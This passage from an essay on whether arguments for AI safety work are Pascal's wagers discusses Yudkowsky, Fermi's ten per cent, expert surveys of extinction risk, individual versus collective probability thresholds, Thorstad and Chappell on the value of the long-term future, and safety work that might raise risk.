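The story is a good reason to distrust a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't support 10⁻¹⁷ or show that a donation lowers the risk instead of raising it. With 10⁵² lives at stake, Bostrom's argument holds at almost any probability a person could believe, as Alexander himself said. This bothered Matthews, because such an argument hardly needs evidence about AI. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify holding back the rest except as a way to stay sane.

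### Yudkowsky and Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky did not want to defend the argument that Matthews attacked. In the 2013 discussion of Kaas's essay, he wrote three times in capital letters that Pascal's wager is "defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs". He said he had made this point in small letters many times, including in the 2009 post, but people hadn't paid attention.

A critic in the same thread had accused MIRI of relying on a 1 in 2,000 chance that AI safety work would save the world, citing a recorded talk. Before checking the talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown the argument if the estimate in the talk was no higher than that. He found four estimates: an 80 per cent chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80 per cent chance that it kills everyone if nobody adds safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people manage to add them, and a 30 per cent chance that current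 work is the reason they succeed. Multiplied together, these give a little over 7 per cent. Yudkowsky disagreed with some of the inputs but said that sane people act on 7 per cent chances of large payoffs all the time, for example when they start internet companies. The critic objected that the 30 per cent estimate was absurdly confident.

Yudkowsky set out his position more fully that year in the essay about the physicist Enrico Fermi, which starts from a story in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms, and that this would make nuclear weapons possible. Fermi responded "Nuts!" When Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons. Rabi asked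 what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it, and that a patient with pneumonia would be alarmed by a ten per cent chance of death.

Yudkowsky thought the mistake was the ten per cent estimate itself, although the exchange looks like a victory for multiplying a low probability by a large impact. He knew of no physical reason for such a low figure, and he suspected that Fermi had made it up to play the sober doubter. If Fermi had anticipated Rabi's answer, he might have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, or whatever would end the conversation. A rule about multiplying by large impacts would not have helped, because someone who invents probabilities can always invent a smaller one.

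Yudkowsky wanted people to give up both of two habits. One is multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts, which he rejected "in all its forms" because people who stake their lives on odds of 1 in 10,000 nearly always fail, however big the prize. The other is finding clever reasons to make probabilities tiny. For example, a sceptic could have dismissed Szilard by grouping him with the many people who wrongly believe that the fate of the world depends on them, or by noting that no experiment had yet produced a chain reaction. Yudkowsky rejected any rule for judging probabilities this way if it would doom a planet that really was in danger.

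That test catches rules that ignore real dangers, but it doesn't penalise rules that raise false alarms. Yudkowsky recognised the harm false alarms do, and warned that someone who panics at every 0.01 per cent chance of disaster will find dozens of them and have no attention left for a threat that is plainly more likely.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Fermi. At the time of the conversation, nobody had shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons, and Fermi was planning the experiment to find out. He also had reason for doubt, because if uranium exploded whenever enough of it came together, natural deposits would have vanished long ago. A bomb required uranium stable enough to survive in the ground for billions of years but unstable enough for engineers to set off, which seemed a narrow range. Yudkowsky answered that nature had already used up the unstable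 materials, so the survivors should include some that were only just stable, and people would look for exactly those. A commenter replied that there were only three candidates, one form of thorium and two of uranium, and that the most common form of uranium won't work in a bomb.

Fermi's estimate may well have been reasonable, then, but Rabi's answer doesn't depend on whether it was. Ten per cent is far too high to count as Pascalian, so Szilard had good reason to keep asking whether Fermi had calculated the figure or made it up.

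When asked where he would draw the line, Yudkowsky said he was usually happy to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1 per cent. Ten per cent was too high to ignore, though he would feel uneasy about building his life around it. His lower figure matches the 1 in 1,000 that Roko had proposed for cryonics, and both would rule out some sensible precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the extra risk from crossing one road without looking at perhaps eight in a million, yet nobody thinks that looking is a mistake. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that he sometimes avoided dangers that small. He also thought large projects with tiny chances of success could be ignored because the world faces enough serious threats that someone who wants to save it can find one with better odds. This reasoning only works while a better option exists. In a 2022 discussion, after Yudkowsky had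 become very pessimistic about humanity's prospects, a commenter suggested that work on AI would become Pascalian at roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance was still above 1 per cent.

Yudkowsky also came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging". He complained that people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged that they get from any high-stakes appeal, whether or not the probability is low. He had meant it for a problem with numbers so large that no ordinary penalty for complexity can offset them. Even 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms within range of telescopes, is too small to cause that problem, so Bostrom's 10⁵² lives do not amount to a mugging in Yudkowsky's sense. But an argument that multiplies those lives by 10⁻¹⁷ is still Pascalian in the ordinary sense.

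### How likely do people think it is?

The writer Ozy Brennan took up Yudkowsky's complaint in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan had been asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They answered 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a chance of one in a sextillion and then argued that it mattered because the future is so large. Brennan's own guess was about 1 per cent, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison. People reason about chances of that size without trouble.

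Brennan explained that the people in this sample gave such high numbers because someone who concludes that AI will probably kill everyone is more likely to look for a job preventing it than someone who concludes that it will only automate programming. The answers are therefore better evidence of what motivates people in the field than of how large the danger is. Critics of this style of argument add that calling 1 per cent an ordinary probability doesn't make it the right one. A person can assign 1 per cent to any number of alarming claims, much as Cargile could invent a new god for every real number.

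Larger surveys avoid some of the selection problem. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, most of whom do not work on safety. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10 per cent when the question included human inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures in a 2022 tournament that covered several threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pathogens. The median forecast for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with excellent records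 on shorter-range questions.

Even the superforecasters' median estimate, about 0.38 per cent, is above the 0.1 per cent that Yudkowsky was willing to ignore. Anyone who calls the baseline probability Pascalian has to explain why all these groups' estimates are far too high.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases to count and there is no comparable theory. Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and a good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't show that they can judge an event unlike any before it.

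This objection applies equally to a confident estimate of one in a million and a confident estimate of 10 per cent, so it does not support dismissing the risk as Pascalian. Nor does it infer a small probability from large stakes. It does weaken the case for any policy that makes sense only if a particular estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

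## Which probability has to be large?

If an AI catastrophe has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of happening, the danger itself is not Pascalian, but work to prevent it still might be. Disputes about AI risk and Pascal's Wager often confuse three probabilities, any of which can be high while another is tiny: the baseline probability of a catastrophe, the chance that a particular action prevents it, and the chance that the future would otherwise hold astronomically many lives.

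*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) uses a story to separate the danger from the remedy. ("P(doom)" is slang for the baseline probability.) At the end of time, God will flip a fair coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the passer-by says this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

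Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing that. The 50 per cent is the probability if the passer-by does nothing, but whether the offer is worth taking depends on how much handing over the wallet would change that probability. The change is half of one in a bajillion, because the coin might land heads anyway.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that individuals working on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference. The outcome is still open, and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence those leaders through other people. This argument gives little support for any particular probability. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, the whole chain works 1 time in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it works 1 time in 100 million. Both probabilities are higher than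 in the case of the stranger in the alley, but they would justify very different sacrifices. One commenter asked Thornley for his estimate of the probability, and how high it had to be to justify devoting a whole career rather than taking a small precaution like wearing a seat belt.

In a LessWrong comment on Thornley's essay, another reader defended people who answer the Pascal charge by citing the baseline risk. The reader said these people are usually arguing about what a government or society should do, and assume that a society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley accepted this for governments. But he had mostly heard the answer given to individuals wondering whether to join the field, and for them the step from "catastrophe is likely" to "I can avert it" is too doubtful to leave out.

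### One person's share of a large effort

Yudkowsky faced this problem in 2013, when he renounced all multiplying of tiny probabilities by large impacts. A reader asked whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI. The reader thought MIRI had a non-tiny chance of reducing the risk, and that enough good was at stake to justify the gift even though $100 would raise this chance only by a tiny amount. Yudkowsky had no objection, and the reader sent the money. When a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can change the probability of success only very slightly. Yudkowsky would call the argument Pascal's wager only if the whole path to a good outcome for humanity had a tiny probability, and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether to work on a different risk.

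In 2015, Robert Wiblin, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated one person's share of the chance of making the difference. He imagined someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity builds a superintelligence within a century, and a 30 per cent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. A team of five, working on it from then on for their whole careers, might raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10 per cent gives the team a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000.

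Wiblin thought the estimate passed a sanity check because five more people would have increased the effort then under way by a fifth. The field is far larger today, so another five would matter less. He compared the work to voting, or to adding one more researcher to the search for a malaria cure. He was happy for critics to call his numbers much too optimistic, or to doubt that anyone could tell whether the work would help or harm, but he wanted them to give arguments instead of using "Pascal's mugging" as a quick dismissal.

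Gregory Lewis found more examples in safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash from engine failure. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, although a pilot who skipped the training would very probably come to no harm. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis says that people admire this diligence and don't regard it as falling for Pascal's mugging. He proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold above which a risk shouldn't be dismissed as Pascalian, though working on it may still be a waste of money.

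Airlines have the record of past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing for AI. One commenter on Lewis's essay thought a probability is Pascalian because it lacks good evidence, not because it is small. On this view, if astronomers could show from extensive observation that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, people should take the figure at face value, but a figure that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis preferred to reduce a badly supported estimate, perhaps severely, and then treat it like any other probability.

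The probability of making a difference can be much larger for a group than for any one of its members. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that 10,000 people working on safety reduce this to 9 per cent, each contributing equally. Together they have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is worth 80 million expected lives. Each worker's share is a one in a million chance, or 8,000 expected lives.

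Suppose everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. The joint effort is well above that threshold, but each worker's share is a hundred times too small. If all 10,000 workers apply the rule to themselves, none of them does the work and they give up the 80 million. Their shares can't all be worth nothing, because the changes in risk from adding workers one at a time must sum to one percentage point, an average of one in a million each. The next recruit may contribute less than average, since newcomers to a crowded field probably add less than early workers did.

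The chance of success can stay tiny even when many people's efforts are counted together. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines a vast number of people who all face the same mugger and all pay. The chance that any of them gets the reward is still tiny, because every reward depends on whether he has magical powers. AI safety could be similar. If there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that anybody could make advanced AI safe, 10,000 workers would all depend on that same chance, and their work would be Pascalian by Yudkowsky's test.

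### What a cut-off applies to

Some philosophers recommend ignoring small probabilities. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small ones as zero whatever the stakes, because in cases like Pascal's mugging those who maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and near death. Proposed cut-offs vary widely. The EA Forum's *Summary* of a later paper by Kosonen lists two from the eighteenth century. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it is the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, which most people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million, and Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he regards the choice as partly subjective.

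Kosonen tests the idea on Shivani, a donor with $10,000 whom the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill invented. On cautious assumptions, AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and $1 billion of safety spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. The $1 billion then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe, and Shivani's donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The table applies each cut-off to these two cases and to the worked example.

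| Cut-off | Shivani's $10,000 (1 in 10 billion) | One worker (1 in a million) | $1 billion (1 in 100,000) | All 10,000 workers (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | ignore | ignore | ignore | count |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | ignore | ignore | count | count |
| Borel, 1 in a million | ignore | on the line | count | count |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | count | count | count | count |

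Shivani can donate under Monton's cut-off without considering anyone else's gift, but under the older cut-offs the verdict depends on whether she counts only her own gift or everyone's.

Monton and Nicholas Smith, who both discount small probabilities, have answered part of this question. Kosonen reports that they think one person's similar choices over time should be considered together, and that nobody should discount if the total probability is above the cut-off. So a pedestrian can't excuse a lifetime of crossing roads without looking by pointing out that each crossing is nearly safe. Kosonen considers extending this rule to the choices of many people. In her example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defence systems could be fired at it, each with a small cost and a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But operators who ignore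 tiny probabilities won't fire, because they would rather save the small cost, and the asteroid will hit.

To avoid this, the operators have to consider what they can achieve together. But then Shivani should also consider what she and the other donors can achieve together, and Kosonen thinks they have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If there is no good way to count people together, rules that ignore small probabilities lead to disaster in the asteroid case, which makes them implausible. Kosonen concludes that such rules do not defeat longtermism either way.

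Kosonen admits that counting people together has its own difficulties. Somebody has to decide whether children, future generations or distant aliens belong to the group. What one person ought to do can depend on how many strangers elsewhere face the same choice. A commenter on the EA Forum summary asked why someone who cares only about consequences should consider a collective probability. Shivani controls only where her own money goes, so the donors' joint success is not one of her options.

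The cut-off still fails if Shivani looks only at her own options. Kosonen gives a case with a 5 per cent risk of AI catastrophe and an unrealistically high cut-off of 2 per cent. Shivani can fund a malaria charity that saves two lives, a pure safety project that lowers the risk to 3 per cent, or a mixed project that lowers it to 4 per cent and saves one life. She prefers the pure project to the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed project, because a one-point difference doesn't count and the charity saves more lives. But she also prefers the mixed project to the pure one, because they too differ by only one point and the mixed project saves a life. So if she compares the options in pairs, she will prefer another option to any she picks.

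A donor who maximises expected value avoids both problems, because one in a million multiplied by 8 billion is 8,000 however people divide the work. But that donor has no protection against the mugger. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, looked for a middle way and found it hard to think of any rule that rejects mainstream longtermist projects without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He still thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests a rough threshold of 1 in 10,000, but applies it to the risk and not to each person's share, because otherwise nobody would work on problems too big for one person to affect much.

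### The chance of a vast future

A reader of Brennan's essay on AI risk thought that quoting high odds of extinction missed the point of critics who call strong longtermism a Pascal's wager. Those critics are thinking of the small probability that the future will contain septillions of people. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the very long-run future are the most important feature of our most important choices today, and it relies on multiplying that probability by all those lives. A high risk of extinction soon makes a vast future less likely, so the comparison with Pascal becomes more apt. The reader agreed that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be alarming for the sake of people alive now, but objected to the claim that any reduction in the risk, however small, outweighs almost everything else.

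Some arguments for AI safety do not depend on a vast future population. The 8,000 expected lives in the worked example are all those of people already alive. On Kosonen's more cautious figures, Shivani's donation saves an expected 0.8 lives among today's 8 billion people, while the same money given to a malaria charity saves about 2.5. The donation then saves more lives than the charity only if future lives are counted, but septillions of them are not required. Kosonen calculates that more than 25 billion would be enough, and a population of 11 billion with 80-year lifespans reaches that total in 182 years.

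Strong longtermists usually claim that their preferred causes do far more good than malaria charities. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges this claim with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

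If people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f without changing later risks, they raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and all the expected later ones. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. In the worked example, cutting the risk from 10 to 9 per cent is worth a tenth of a century. With Kosonen's population figures, that is about 1.4 billion lives, or nearly 140,000 for each worker. This is a great deal of good for one career, but many orders of magnitude less than septillions of future people would imply.

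Thorstad thinks that strong longtermists can best escape this result by arguing that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He considers this probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that "probably false" is not enough. A 1 per cent chance of a million safe centuries adds 10,000 centuries in expectation, far more than the four from the constant-risk model. To keep the expected stakes low, a critic has to show that every model with a vast future is vanishingly unlikely, or that equally large harms cancel the benefits.

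In December 2025 Thorstad called this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He offered the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future spends eternity tied up and listening to Christmas carols, to show how easy it is to name scenarios with enormous stakes, and said he would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is less far-fetched, but it usually combines several strong claims: that the risk this century is 10 or 20 per cent, that it will drop within a few centuries and by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad didn't think 1 per cent, or even 1 in 100,000, was an obvious probability for all of these together. He added that each further doubtful premise a longtermist defends in this way reduces the expected value again.

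Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his 1 per cent was an illustration, and that "this hypothesis is probably false" doesn't imply "the expected stakes are low". He also denied that Thorstad's scepticism was the neutral starting point, arguing that it takes great confidence to rule out settling other star systems within two thousand years.

Chappell is right about the inference, but Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for the 1 per cent. Commenters on their posts offered a few arguments. One observed that people want to survive and will keep trying to make the world safer, while nobody is trying to bring about the time of carols. Another, replying to Chappell, first objected that a vast future requires implausible confidence about distant centuries, then withdrew the objection because surviving for N centuries is evidence that the risk per century is low,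 so the risk might reasonably fall in proportion to 1/N. This makes a large difference to the model. If the risk is 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the next, 6.7 per cent in the third and so on, humanity can expect to survive about 430,000 of the ten million centuries before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Whether the real risk will fall like this is still a guess, but the pattern doesn't require a sudden drop.

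### Work that raises the risk

Another comment on Thornley's essay raised a problem for all of these calculations. A person with a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one. The commenter believed that most people in the field think some respected safety projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider both chances.

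The chance of making a difference is then the gap between two small probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose a worker has three chances in a million of preventing the catastrophe and two in a million of causing it. The net effect is one in a million, or 8,000 expected lives saved. If the chance of causing it is instead four in a million, the same career loses 8,000 expected lives. This is the many-gods objection, with a safety project that backfires in place of a god who punishes belief. Safety researchers are better placed than Pascal, because they can look for evidence about which projects help and drop the ones that don't. But the argument for adding up many people's effects also applies to harm. If 10,000 people follow a mistaken approach and each adds one in a million to the risk, together they raise it from 10 per cent to 11.
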